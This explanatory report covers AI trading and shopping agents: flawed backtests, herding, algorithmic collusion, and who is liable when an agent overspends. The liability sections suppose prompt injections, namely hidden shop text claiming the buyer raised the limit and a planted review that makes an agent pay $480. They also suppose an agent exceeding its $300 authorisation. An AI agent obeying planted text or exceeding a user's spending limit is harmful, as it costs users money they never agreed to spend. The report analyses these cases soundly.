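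Wang's own backtest covers three periods. Each agent started with a simulated $100,000 and chose from 56 large US companies. Every fifth trading day, it read market data and up to three recent headlines per company, then placed its orders. It could own at most ten stocks, couldn't borrow, and paid realistic trading costs. In the runs below, Wang hid the dates and company names from the agents. The index fund tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

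| Period | Average return of each of the six models | Index fund | Trend-following rule | Agents' average share in stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2026, rising market | −0.6% to +8.1% | +12.1% | +19.0% | 57% |
| 2022, falling market | −8.4% to +1.4% | −18.6% | −5.9% | 44% |
| 2020, crash and rebound | +0.9% to +25.4% | +17.2% | +67.4% | 49% |

In 2022 all six models lost less than the index fund, mainly because they kept more than half their money in cash. To separate such effects from skill, Wang calculated each agent's alpha, the return left after subtracting what the portfolio earned from movements in the whole market and in broad types of stock. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

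The trend-following rule's result in the table benefits from hindsight. Wang tested five simple rules, and an investor choosing among them in January 2026 couldn't have known which would do best. One that bought stocks at 20-day highs lost 6.5% that year.

In the 2020 crash, the agents sold low and bought back late. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at the bottom, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. They also tended to buy companies with good news, but returns barely changed when Wang removed the headlines, and even giving the agents headlines about the wrong companies made no significant difference.

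The agents were much better at following rules. When Wang told a GPT-based agent to keep 30% in cash in uncertain markets, the share of its money in stocks fell by 30 percentage points and its largest loss shrank by 9 points. On Barton and colleagues' memecoin platform, owners who gave their agents concrete, numerical instructions made a profit far more often than usual. A customer with a sound strategy may therefore get more from an agent than a customer who asks it to find one.

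Wang tested small and mid-size models, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do better.

### Why a good backtest can mislead

A language model may have read about the test period during training, so it can do well in a backtest by remembering which stocks rose, yet be no use for future trading. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved during parts of 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction.

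Backtests can also give the agent news too early. Many match headlines to prices by date, so a headline from 4:05 p.m. can influence a trade at that day's 4 p.m. closing price. Wang tested a rule that bought a stock after good company news and bet against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.07% when trades were placed at the next opening price after publication.

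Even the choice of stocks can introduce hindsight into a backtest. Wang's 56 companies are large today, which means they did well in the past. Buying equal amounts of all of them at the start of 2020 would have taken no skill and earned 40.1% that year, compared with 17.2% for the index fund. Some backtests also leave out trading costs, an omission that would have made the memecoin agents look much better.

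Luck is harder to remove than any of these errors. Suppose an agent has no skill, and its daily return differs from the index by a random amount, typically about 1 percentage point. Random gaps grow with the square root of time, so over ten trading days the typical gap is:

1% × √10 ≈ 3.2%

If eight such agents compete for two weeks, the winner will beat the index by about 4.5% on average. An advertiser could annualise that figure and report a gain of about 200%.

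Now suppose that another agent really is skilled and beats the index by 5% a year, or 0.02% a day. Its lead stands out from luck only when it is about twice the typical random gap:

0.02% × n = 2 × 1% × √n

This gives n = 10,000 trading days, or 40 years. An agent that beat the index by 0.2% a day, about 50% a year, would need only 100 days. A contest that lasts a few weeks can therefore detect only an advantage even larger than that.

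Real agents vary about as much as this example suggests. In Wang's backtest, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting number ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, compared with a gap of only 8.7 points between the best and worst models of 2026.

### The study behind a 46% return

In August 2026, Crowdfund Insider cited a study reporting an annual return of about 46% as an example of agents beating the market, but added that such results were probably too good to be true. In that study, *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) had a leading AI model search the web each night from April 2025 to January 2026 and score about 1,000 large US companies before the market opened. The model couldn't have remembered the stocks' returns, because they hadn't happened yet.

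Chen and Pu then calculated what a portfolio of the 20 highest-scoring stocks would have earned if someone had updated it every morning. It gained about 50% in nine months, while the Russell 1000, an index of the same large companies, gained about 26%. The 46% is the alpha, converted to an annual rate:

0.184% a day × 252 trading days ≈ 46%

That alpha is larger than the portfolio's lead over the index, which averaged about 0.11 percentage points a day over the 158 days analysed (a gain of about 0.26% a day against 0.15%). The alpha is larger because Chen and Pu estimated that the portfolio rose by only about 0.3% when the market rose by 1%, so they credited little of the gain to the market. That estimate is surprisingly low, since the model's favourite companies included Nvidia and Broadcom, whose shares usually swing more than the market.

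A mismatch in timing may be responsible. Chen and Pu measured the portfolio from one morning's opening price to the next, whereas the standard data on market returns run from close to close. If they didn't correct for this, part of the market's gain could have been counted as alpha. The plain lead of 0.11% a day is also too small to rule out luck, since it is only about 1.5 times the uncertainty that their statistics imply for the alpha.

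The draft has other problems. Its text gives an alpha of 0.184% a day, but its tables give 0.334%. The portfolio also put more money into larger companies, so a few of the largest could dominate its return. Trading costs are a smaller concern. The portfolio replaced 57% of its stocks each day, but the shares were so easy to trade that this would have cost a small investor only about 0.01% a day.

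Chen and Pu's result is still a reason to keep testing. Wang's agents had far less information, because they couldn't search the web and chose from 56 companies instead of 1,000. Public tests may also miss the best agents. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, expects owners to keep quiet about such strategies once they start to work. He could be right, but that gives a retail customer no reason to expect a profit from an ordinary agent.

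### How agents could herd

Herding means that many traders buy or sell the same thing at the same time. They may copy one another, or they may reach the same conclusion separately.

AI agents seem less likely than people to copy other traders. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment by Hansen and Lee, who gave language models a test that researchers had run on finance professionals. Each participant had private information and could also be influenced by others' trades. The models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. When Hansen and Lee told the models to maximise profit, they copied more, sometimes when copying wasn't profitable.

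But agents that never copy can still make the same mistake if they share a model or read the same news. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express the risk as a formula. If N agents make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, then:

variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

As the number of agents grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but ρσ² remains. Suppose 1,000 agents each buy or sell about ten shares by mistake. If their errors are independent, most cancel out, and the total error is typically about 316 shares. If the correlation between errors is 0.5, the total is typically about 7,100 shares.

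Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and found that the more capable models' errors were more alike. Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. Seven models are a small sample, but if the pattern holds, spreading customers across several AI companies may protect the market less than hoped.

They then simulated a market for one asset. When the agents received accurate information about its value, adding more agents brought the price closer to that value. When every agent read the same false commentary, which claimed the asset was worth 25% to 30% less than it seemed, adding more agents made the price less accurate. With only AI agents in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the test resembles a prompt injection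 that reaches every agent at once.

Barton and colleagues recorded herding among agents that traded users' own money. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of their 3,454 active agents bought the same memecoin within an hour. All of these agents ran on one Qwen model and chose from at most 12 tokens, so their agreement is less surprising than it would be on the stock market. Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten agents sold within ten minutes. That threshold is low, because the agents averaged about 100 transactions every ten minutes.

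The software around a model can cause herding too. On the second platform, agents saw a list of the three tokens that had risen most. They were 1.75 times as likely to choose the third-ranked token as the fourth, which wasn't on the list. A broker that shows every agent the same short list could therefore push them towards the same stocks, even if they run on different models.

Other evidence suggests that models differ a lot in how they trade. *Machine Spirits* (2026) put language models in a small laboratory market and found a wide range of behaviour. In Alpha Arena, Claude mostly bet on rising prices, while Gemini was willing to bet on falling ones. These differences could make a mixed group of agents less likely to herd than the memecoin traders were.

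*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) found no study that had applied the standard measures of herding to agents trading in live markets. In a June letter, seven members of Congress asked the SEC whether it had assessed the risk (Office of Representative Foster, 2026).

### How automatic orders fed on one another in 2010

During the 2010 flash crash, an investment firm was using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 without regard to price. According to the official report, the program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This increased the volume, so the program sold faster.

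If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 9,000 in the next. If the fast traders then doubled that volume by passing contracts back and forth, the program would try to sell 18,000, even though no new investors had arrived who wanted to keep them. The exchange eventually paused trading in the futures for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return, and prices began to recover.

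Language models are too slow to take part in exchanges like these, but the stop orders they leave with a broker can execute quickly enough. *Agentic Trading* (2026) warns that many such orders could trigger together. Suppose thousands of agents buy a stock at about $50, and their shared model tends to set a stop 5% below the purchase price. If the stock falls to about $47.50, many of them sell at once. Those sales push the price down further and may trigger other investors' stops at $47.

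### Collusion without communication

Trading algorithms can also learn to keep their profits high at other investors' expense. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) showed in simulations that the algorithms can do this without communicating and without anyone intending it.

The incentive is easiest to see with two traders who both know an asset is worth $12 more than its current price. Each unit either trader buys raises the price by $1, which reduces the profit on every unit.

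| What they do | Units bought | Price rise | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 each | $8 | $16 each |
| Both hold back | 3 each | $6 | $18 each |
| One holds back and the other does not | 3 and 4.5 | $7.50 | $13.50 and $20.25 |

Two traders earn more if both limit their buying, but each has an incentive to buy more while the other holds back. Human traders might need an agreement to resist this incentive.

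Dou and colleagues' algorithms used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. The algorithm keeps a table of how valuable each action has been in each situation. It usually picks the action with the highest value but sometimes tries one at random. After each trade it updates the table:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + ρ × best value in the next situation)

Here α is the weight on the latest experience, and ρ is the weight on future profits.

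When random orders from other investors were small, the algorithms learned a pattern of reward and punishment. After a modest price move, which showed that both had traded cautiously, they traded cautiously again. After a large move, they traded aggressively for a while, which reduced everyone's profit. They had learned only which action was most profitable after each kind of price move, without understanding any of it as punishment.

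When random orders were large, prices no longer revealed who had held back, but the algorithms still earned more than they would have by competing. The reason was a flaw in how they learned. Suppose an aggressive trade is worth $16 on average and a cautious one $15, and α is 0.1. Ignoring future profits, one unlucky trade that loses $84 cuts the estimate for aggressive trading to:

0.9 × $16 + 0.1 × (−$84) = $6

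The algorithm now trades cautiously and rarely tries the aggressive trade again, so it doesn't collect the results that would correct the low estimate left by an unlucky loss. After a lucky gain, it would keep trading aggressively until average results brought the estimate back down. Over time, bad luck therefore drives the algorithms towards caution, which happens to benefit them all.

Both kinds of collusion made prices less accurate and the asset harder to trade without moving its price. Learning algorithms may also raise costs for ordinary investors more directly. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites simulations by Cont and Xiong in which competing market makers, the firms that quote prices to buyers and sellers, learned to keep the gap between those prices above the competitive level.

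Dou and colleagues' results depend on strong assumptions. The basic simulation has only two informed traders, who know exactly what the asset is worth and meet repeatedly. Collusion weakens as the number of informed traders grows. This setup could describe a few trading firms that dominate a market, but it hardly fits thousands of small retail agents that run on language models and rarely know more than anyone else. Goldstein (2026) notes in slides for a European Central Bank forum that limited data make the question hard to study in real markets. The slides also describe newer simulations in which algorithms that plan ahead inflate a bubble together and then sell, causing a crash.

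Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because colluding requires a secret agreement and these algorithms have none. The distinction matters for deciding whether anyone broke the law, but investors would get worse prices either way.

### Could agents make markets steadier?

Agents could also improve markets. They don't get tired or frightened, and they can leave an order unattended at a fair price for days. An agent that buys when others panic gives sellers someone to trade with. Ross and colleagues' simulation supports this view as long as the agents' information is sound. In the memecoin market, nearly 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods that included both buying and selling, so the agents didn't all trade in one direction for long.

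Wang's agents, by contrast, sold most of their stocks before the market reached its lowest point in the simulated crash of 2020, even though they had no feelings to overcome. If agents with a large share of the market did the same, they would deepen the crash. An explicit rule might prevent this, since the agents closely followed the rule about cash.

Retail agents still hold too little money to have much effect on the whole market. Robinhood's agent accounts hold about $250 million, while the companies in Chen and Pu's study were worth about $66 trillion in total. Even if agents at other brokers held a hundred times as much as Robinhood's, they would have less than 0.1% of that total.

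Agents could have a larger effect on a single stock. The median company in Chen and Pu's study had $365 million of its shares traded each day. If 45% of the money in Robinhood's agent accounts went into one such company within an hour, as 45% of the active memecoin agents bought one token, the orders would equal about 30% of its usual daily trading. Shares of smaller companies usually trade far less, so a much smaller group of agents could move their prices.

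## Is a customer bound by an agent's purchase, and who pays for a mistake?

Customers who let an agent buy for them are usually bound by its orders, even ones they never saw and would have refused. They may still be able to recover their money by returning the goods, having the bank reverse the payment, or claiming compensation from the agent's developer. Different rules govern each remedy, so a customer whose bank refuses to reverse the payment may still get a refund from the shop.

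Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy a particular pair of sneakers for less than $300. The agent has the customer's card and permission to use it without asking. It finds the sneakers and pays $480.

### How an automated order becomes a contract

Under US law, two programs can make a contract without their owners knowing. The main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model statute that every state except New York has adopted in some form. Minnesota's version of Section 14, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes as *Automated Transactions*, lets the parties' "electronic agents" form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The term covers any program that acts without a person's review, including a language model or the software in a water pitcher that orders its own filters.

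Section 14 makes the contract possible but leaves open whom it binds. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters' official comment counts the acts of a person's program as the person's own. Similarly, under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. In the sneaker case, the shop therefore has to show that the order came from the customer's agent, but not that the customer was willing to pay $480.

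UETA does let shoppers cancel some mistaken orders. If a shopper types 11 instead of 1 into a shop's automated order form, and the form offers no chance to correct it, the shopper can cancel by promptly telling the shop and returning the goods unused. But that rule covers mistakes a person makes when dealing with someone else's program. It probably doesn't help the sneaker customer, who typed nothing into the shop's form and whose own agent made the mistake.

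The nearest thing to a common international rule is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, adopted in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated action. Otherwise, it attributes the action to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) lists facts that help identify that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The customer deployed the shopping agent and gets the sneakers, but the developer controls much of how the agent works.

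The guide separates attribution from liability. Attributing an order to the customer doesn't settle who finally pays for it, and the customer keeps any claim against the agent's provider.

Under Article 8, which countries may leave out, the seller can't rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. A shop would have no reason to suspect a mistake in an order for one pair of sneakers at the listed price of $480, but it should suspect one if the agent mistook the 300 for a quantity and ordered 300 pairs.

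In the EU, the validity of contracts made by AI agents is mostly a matter for each country's own law. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, ranks the lack of clear rules on this among the most urgent gaps in EU consumer law. But in Britain, the consumer regulator's guidance on AI agents doesn't suggest any concern about whether their contracts are valid, according to Bristows' *Spotlight on Agentic AI*. Courts will probably enforce most of these purchases, since they have long enforced orders placed by simpler programs, but a clear rule would give shops more certainty.

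### Did the customer agree to $480?

In *Algorithmic Contracts* (2017), the law professor Lauren Henry Scholz objected that attributing a program's actions to its user doesn't show that the user agreed to them. Contracts bind people because they chose to be bound. An investor who places a stop order has chosen the rule that triggers it. But someone who uses a program whose decisions nobody can predict or explain may never have intended the terms it accepts, and calling the program a tool hides this problem. The sneaker customer has an even stronger complaint, because the agent paid a price that the customer had expressly ruled out.

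The usual reply is that courts judge a person's intentions by what a reasonable person on the other side would have understood, which is why people are bound by phone contracts they signed without reading. The shop received a normal order and a valid payment, so it had good reason to believe the customer wanted the sneakers. The comparison is imperfect because the phone customer could have read the contract before signing, whereas the terms of the agent's purchase didn't exist when the customer gave permission.

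Another reply is that the customer, by giving the agent a card and an errand, agreed in advance to be bound by whatever it bought. This is convincing for a $280 purchase, but it can't by itself explain why the customer should owe $480, which was outside the authorisation.

The better argument for holding the customer to the $480 is that the customer should bear the agent's risk. The customer picked the agent, gave it the card and could have put a limit on that card, while the shop could do none of this. UNCITRAL likewise starts from the principle that a business using an automated system in its trade bears the risk of what the system does. That principle suits a trading firm that writes and tests its own code better than it suits a consumer, who can't inspect the agent and may have relied on an advertised promise that it sticks to budgets. Even so, the shop is no better able than the customer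 to prevent the error. The developer is better able to prevent it but isn't a party to the sale.

Scholz proposes treating such programs as their users' agents in the legal sense, like a human assistant sent to buy shoes. An assistant's purchase binds the employer if it follows the employer's instructions, or if it exceeds them but the employer gave the shop reason to think it was allowed. For the sneakers, the result is usually the same as under the tool theory, unless the shop knew about the $300 limit.

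A human assistant who overspent would owe the employer the difference, but software has no money, so the customer has to recover the $180 from someone else or bear the loss.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

The leading case on mistakes between programs began in April 2017, when a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, cut its systems off from prices elsewhere and left very few orders on its market. The trading firm B2C2 had a program there that, when it lacked market data, used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the going rate. Quoine's software was automatically closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, and it bought ether for them at B2C2's price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

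Unilateral mistake was central to Quoine's defence in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal. *Algorithmic Contracts*, a Singapore Law Review article that shares Scholz's title, explains that the doctrine applies when one party is wrong about a fundamental term of the contract and the other knows it. The same court had earlier applied the doctrine to buyers who ordered 1,606 printers online at S$66 each when the price should have been S$3,854. The buyers knew the price was wrong, so they couldn't enforce the sale. In Quoine's case, programs made the trades, and nobody on either side knew about them at the time.

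The court asked what B2C2's programmer had known, because both sides' programs were deterministic and their orders followed from what a programmer had written. The mistake would have counted if the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and had tried to profit from that, according to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*. The court considered the programmer's knowledge from the writing of the program until the contract was formed, whereas the trial judge had looked only at the time of writing.

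Quoine lost on this point because B2C2's programmer had chosen the fallback price as a precaution, not as a trap. Fountain Court's *Major Judgment in Cryptocurrency Case Handed Down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that four of the five judges found Quoine liable for reversing the trades. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked how the trades looked to a reasonable trader who learned of them afterwards, and at 250 times the market rate they looked like an obvious error.

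Under the majority's test, a shop that sells sneakers to everyone at $480 would face little legal risk, but one that wrote a $4,800 listing to catch malfunctioning agents would face substantial risk.

The test is harder to apply to the customer's side. A language model may respond differently to the same instruction on different days, and no programmer wrote the rule that led to a particular purchase. The developer didn't know about the order, and the customer knew the instruction but not the price. No court has settled whose knowledge counts when such an agent buys something, and judges outside Singapore don't have to follow *Quoine*. Mance's approach would be easier to apply to AI agents because it doesn't require finding the relevant programmer.

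### When is a payment unauthorised?

A bank's duty to refund a mistaken purchase depends on whether the customer authorised the payment. Customers who give an agent access to their money have usually weakened their claim to a refund.

In the US, Regulation E covers debit cards and bank transfers. It treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer makes it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. People who give their card to a friend are fully liable for any overspending until they tell the bank that the friend may no longer use it. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) applies the same rule to AI agents and calls the question of liability between customer and bank "largely settled".

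The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US retail banks, says it is unclear how existing consumer protections apply to payments made by agents. Regulation E refers to a "person" to whom the consumer gave access, and an AI agent may not be one. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), from a company that sells dispute services to shops, found no guidance on this from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, as of November.

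The uncertainty may matter less than it seems, because the $480 payment looks authorised either way. If the agent counts as a person, the rule about the friend applies. If it is only a tool, the customer made the payment with it, much as they would with a banking app. To win, the customer would need a court to accept that the agent is separate enough to act without authority, yet is not someone to whom the customer gave the card.

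Regulation E also requires banks to correct certain errors, including an "incorrect" transfer. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns banks that they might have to pay for agents' mistakes. But it would be hard to call the sneaker payment incorrect, because the bank transferred exactly what the agent agreed to pay. The customer would have a better claim if the agent had accepted $280 and the shop had then charged $480.

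Credit cards fall under Regulation Z, where a payment is unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a federal appeals court held that a company had to pay for about $89,000 of fuel that a pilot had charged to its card. The company had let him use the card only for certain other flights, but giving it to him had made him look authorised to the fuel sellers. An agent with a valid card and a $300 limit that sellers don't know about is in much the same position, though neither this court nor the CFPB has ruled on software.

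If a payment really is unauthorised, Regulation Z caps the customer's loss at $50. Regulation E's cap is also $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days, but it can rise to $500 after that. The extra liability is only for later transfers that a prompt report would have prevented, so it wouldn't normally increase the loss from a single $480 payment.

Under the EU's Second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the way agreed with the bank. Where the customer set the $300 limit can therefore matter a great deal. If the limit is part of the consent the bank recorded, a $480 payment exceeds it. If the customer only typed it into a chat with the agent, the bank will say it received valid consent for $480. A signed mandate would be useful evidence of the limit, but it is unsettled how EU law divides the loss when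 an agent exceeds its instructions. Britain has similar payment rules, and in October the Treasury closed a consultation on whether they need to change for agents.

PSD2 also gives customers eight weeks to reclaim a payment taken through the shop if they authorised it without an exact amount and it was more than they could reasonably have expected. The rule covers charges such as the one a car rental company makes after the car comes back. A customer who approved "less than $300" has a respectable argument that it also covers an agent's $480 purchase. The bank would answer that the agent agreed to exactly $480, and that the agent's agreement counts as the customer's. No court appears to have decided the question.

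Card networks run their own dispute systems alongside these laws. According to Chargeflow, Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for any actions of an "Agentic Payment Provider". The rules also require the provider to use only criteria the cardholder has defined, so an agent that ignores a $300 limit appears to break them. Visa can disqualify the provider, but it has no separate procedure for customers' disputes over agents' purchases. Visa's rules are contracts among banks, shops and payment companies, and cannot take away the $50 cap that federal law gives the customer.

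### Sending the sneakers back

An EU customer's simplest remedy is to cancel the purchase, since no one has to work out what went wrong. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days for any reason. The shop refunds the price and standard delivery, and the customer typically pays only the return postage, which might be $15 for the agent's $180 mistake.

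The EU right to cancel an online purchase has exceptions, including custom-made goods, food that spoils quickly, and hotel rooms or concert tickets for a fixed date. An agent that books the wrong hotel can therefore leave an EU customer worse off than an agent that buys the wrong shoes. US federal law gives online shoppers no general right to change their minds, so an American customer depends on the shop's return policy or on state law.

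Some EU rules are written as if a person is looking at a screen. A shop must have the consumer explicitly acknowledge that an order means paying, usually with a clearly labelled button. If the shop fails to do so, the consumer isn't bound. Busch thinks it is unclear whether an agent can give this acknowledgement for the consumer. If the agent clicks the button on an ordinary web page, the shop can at least say that it provided one. Checkout interfaces for agents have no buttons, so a customer might argue that the $480 purchase through such an interface never bound them.

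The same difficulty affects the 14-day right to cancel. If a shop fails to tell consumers about this right, they can cancel for up to a further year. If the shop told only the agent, a court would have to decide whether that counts as telling the customer. Busch suggests shops could offer agents a cancellation command alongside the button that EU law now requires for people.

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act*, published on 11 November 2026, would address part of this question. According to Chargeflow, Article 26 would require providers of shopping agents to let consumers choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a set price), or none. A provider with a financial interest in a purchase would have to disclose that interest and get the consumer's confirmation, whichever option the consumer had chosen. Consumers who chose not to confirm any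 contracts would keep their other rights, but national law would still determine whether a contract was valid.

The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and its rules would apply 12 months after entering into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues that the proposal as a whole leaves too much work to users. That criticism seems fair for the setting without confirmations, because a customer who chose it and typed "less than $300" would still need some way to recover the $180.

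### What the developer owes

The developer is the obvious party to blame if the agent ignored a clear limit, but the customer's claim depends first on their contract with the developer. Robinhood's terms, for example, make the customer responsible for what an agent buys with its card. Other contracts may cap the developer's liability, so a customer who proved a $180 loss under a $100 cap would still be $80 short. Goodwin sees disputes between users and the platforms that pay on their behalf as the main legal risk.

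EU courts can disregard a standard term that is seriously unfair to a consumer. EU law also requires digital services to do what the contract promises, which helps the customer if the developer advertised an agent that respects budgets. The usual remedies are a repair, a lower price for the service or an end to the subscription. Compensation for the overpriced sneakers depends on national law. US courts also strike down unfair terms, but less readily, and many consumer contracts there send disputes to private arbitration.

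A developer that also runs a payment service may have further duties. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explain that Regulation E covers companies that agree with a consumer to provide electronic transfers and issue an "access device", which is a card, code or other means of reaching the consumer's account. An agent company with its own wallet might be covered and have to investigate customers' payment errors itself. A company whose software only types a card number into a shop's page probably wouldn't be.

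The EU's new product liability rules would not cover the loss on the sneakers. They apply to products, including software and AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A developer can be liable for a defect without having been careless, but the damage must be death, injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. Under the directive's preamble, purely financial loss does not trigger liability by itself. The customer could have a claim if a defective agent wiped their family photos, but not if it only overspent by $180. US product liability law also generally excludes purely financial losses.

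The developer can also dispute the size of the loss. If the same sneakers cost $480 everywhere, it can argue that the customer received shoes worth the price. A customer who could have returned them for $15 but kept them will struggle to recover $180.

### Three ways to overpay for sneakers

Who is likely to pay for an agent's error depends on what caused it. An intruder can cause one by stealing access to the agent or by tricking it.

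| What went wrong | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the limit | The customer probably owes $480 and depends on the shop's return policy | The customer probably owes $480 but can return the sneakers |
| The shop misled the agent | The customer can probably cancel, with proof of the deception | The customer can return the sneakers; a claim for deception is less certain |
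| An intruder stole access to the agent | The bank refunds all but $50 at most | The bank refunds all but €50 at most, unless the customer was grossly negligent |
| An intruder tricked the agent with planted text | Undecided | Undecided for the payment; the customer can return sneakers that arrive |

If the agent lost track of the limit during a long search, the shop did nothing wrong and the bank followed a valid payment instruction. That leaves the customer with a claim against the developer, which is often too small to justify a lawsuit.

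Now suppose the shop hid text on its page telling agents that the buyer had raised the limit to $500. In the US, customers can generally cancel a contract they made because of a false statement, but here only the agent saw the statement, and the customer relied on it through the agent. A lie to a human assistant would be grounds for cancelling, and it would be odd to treat a lie to a program differently, but this is untested. The shop's deliberate deception would also count against it under *Quoine* and UNCITRAL's Article 8.

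EU rules on misleading practices protect consumers, and Busch finds no provision that protects agents from manipulation. A shop could argue that its hidden line misled no consumer, because no consumer could read it. That argument doesn't matter if the customer can return the sneakers and the shop refunds them. If the shop refuses, the customer may have to dispute the charge through the card network, and will want the agent's record of the page because the shop could delete the line.

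An intruder who steals the login to a customer's agent and orders sneakers for himself is close to an ordinary card thief, because the order isn't the customer's act and the customer doesn't benefit from it. In the EU, the bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If it refuses on the grounds that the customer was grossly negligent, it must prove that. Courts have yet to decide whether giving an AI agent one's payment details could amount to gross negligence.

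A prompt injection is much harder to classify. Suppose someone unconnected with the shop plants a product review that makes the agent pay $480. The intruder never had the card, and the customer had given it to the agent. The bank can therefore say the agent exceeded its instructions, while the customer can call it a theft carried out through the agent. US rules treat a payment as unauthorised if the thief obtained the card by fraud, but they were written for thieves who obtain the card, not for those who manipulate whoever is using it. The customer's case is stronger if the sneakers went to the intruder's address than if they went to the customer's, because then the bank can point out that the customer received the goods.

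## Who is responsible for a trade that an agent places?

The customer bears most losses from an agent's trades, because brokers' terms treat the agent's decisions as the customer's own. The broker must still check the orders it handles, regardless of its terms. Customers get much stronger protection if the agent's choice counts as the broker's recommendation or as investment advice, but US regulators haven't said when it does.

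Suppose a retired customer puts $20,000 into an account for an agent to trade and asks it for steady income with little risk. The agent buys options on a small drug company, a drug trial fails, and the account loses $12,000. The customer can't return the options for a refund, so to recover the money they have to show that somebody else had a duty to prevent the purchase and failed to do so.

### Is the agent's choice a recommendation or investment advice?

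A US broker-dealer must properly handle orders from customers who choose their own investments, but it usually doesn't have to ask whether a trade is wise. If it recommends a trade, it has a stricter duty under Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019. It must reasonably believe that the trade is in the customer's best interest, considering its cost, the customer's circumstances and the available alternatives, as Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) explains. Few brokers could justify recommending these options to a retiree who asked for low risk.

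Whether a message counts as a recommendation depends partly on whether it calls on the customer to act and how closely it is tailored to them. If an agent picks an options trade for the retiree's account and shows them a "confirm" button, that looks like a recommendation. If the agent buys the options without asking, it hasn't called on anyone to act, so the retiree might have less protection under this rule, even though they never had a chance to refuse.

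The Investment Advisers Act may fill that gap. It defines an adviser as a person or firm in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. Advisers have a fiduciary duty to advise their clients with care and put their clients' interests first. In 2019 the SEC took the view that a broker with unlimited discretion over a customer's account is acting as an adviser.

On that reasoning, whoever chooses the retiree's investments without asking should have an adviser's duties. It is unclear who that is when software makes the choice. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, names three candidates: the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it and the firm that licenses it to users. The lawyers think the SEC may end up deciding case by case through enforcement, which could mean years of litigation.

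### Does the developer have to register?

A company that sells the same chatbot to people who want recipes and people who want stock tips can reasonably argue that it isn't an investment adviser, because advising on securities isn't its business. A startup that charges $30 a month for a stock-picking agent could hardly argue that. It might rely instead on an exception for publishers, which the Supreme Court applied to investment newsletters in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). But that exception protects impersonal advice sent to every subscriber, and the retiree's agent chose the options for one person's account.

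The developer could also be a broker, which US law defines as someone in the business of carrying out securities trades for others. Debevoise thinks a tool designed or sold to help place other people's trades could make its developer or operator a broker, depending on what the tool does. Regulators have long treated a fee for each trade as a sign of brokerage, so a flat subscription is safer for the developer to charge.

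In April 2026 the SEC's staff set out when providers of websites and apps that help people trade crypto securities from their own digital wallets can operate without registering as broker-dealers. The provider must not perform a broker's functions, such as exercising discretion, routing orders or holding customers' assets, according to *SEC staff issues statement on broker-dealer registration for crypto user interfaces* by the law firm McDermott. The website or app must also let users change its default settings and must not recommend specific transactions, according to Pillsbury, another law firm.

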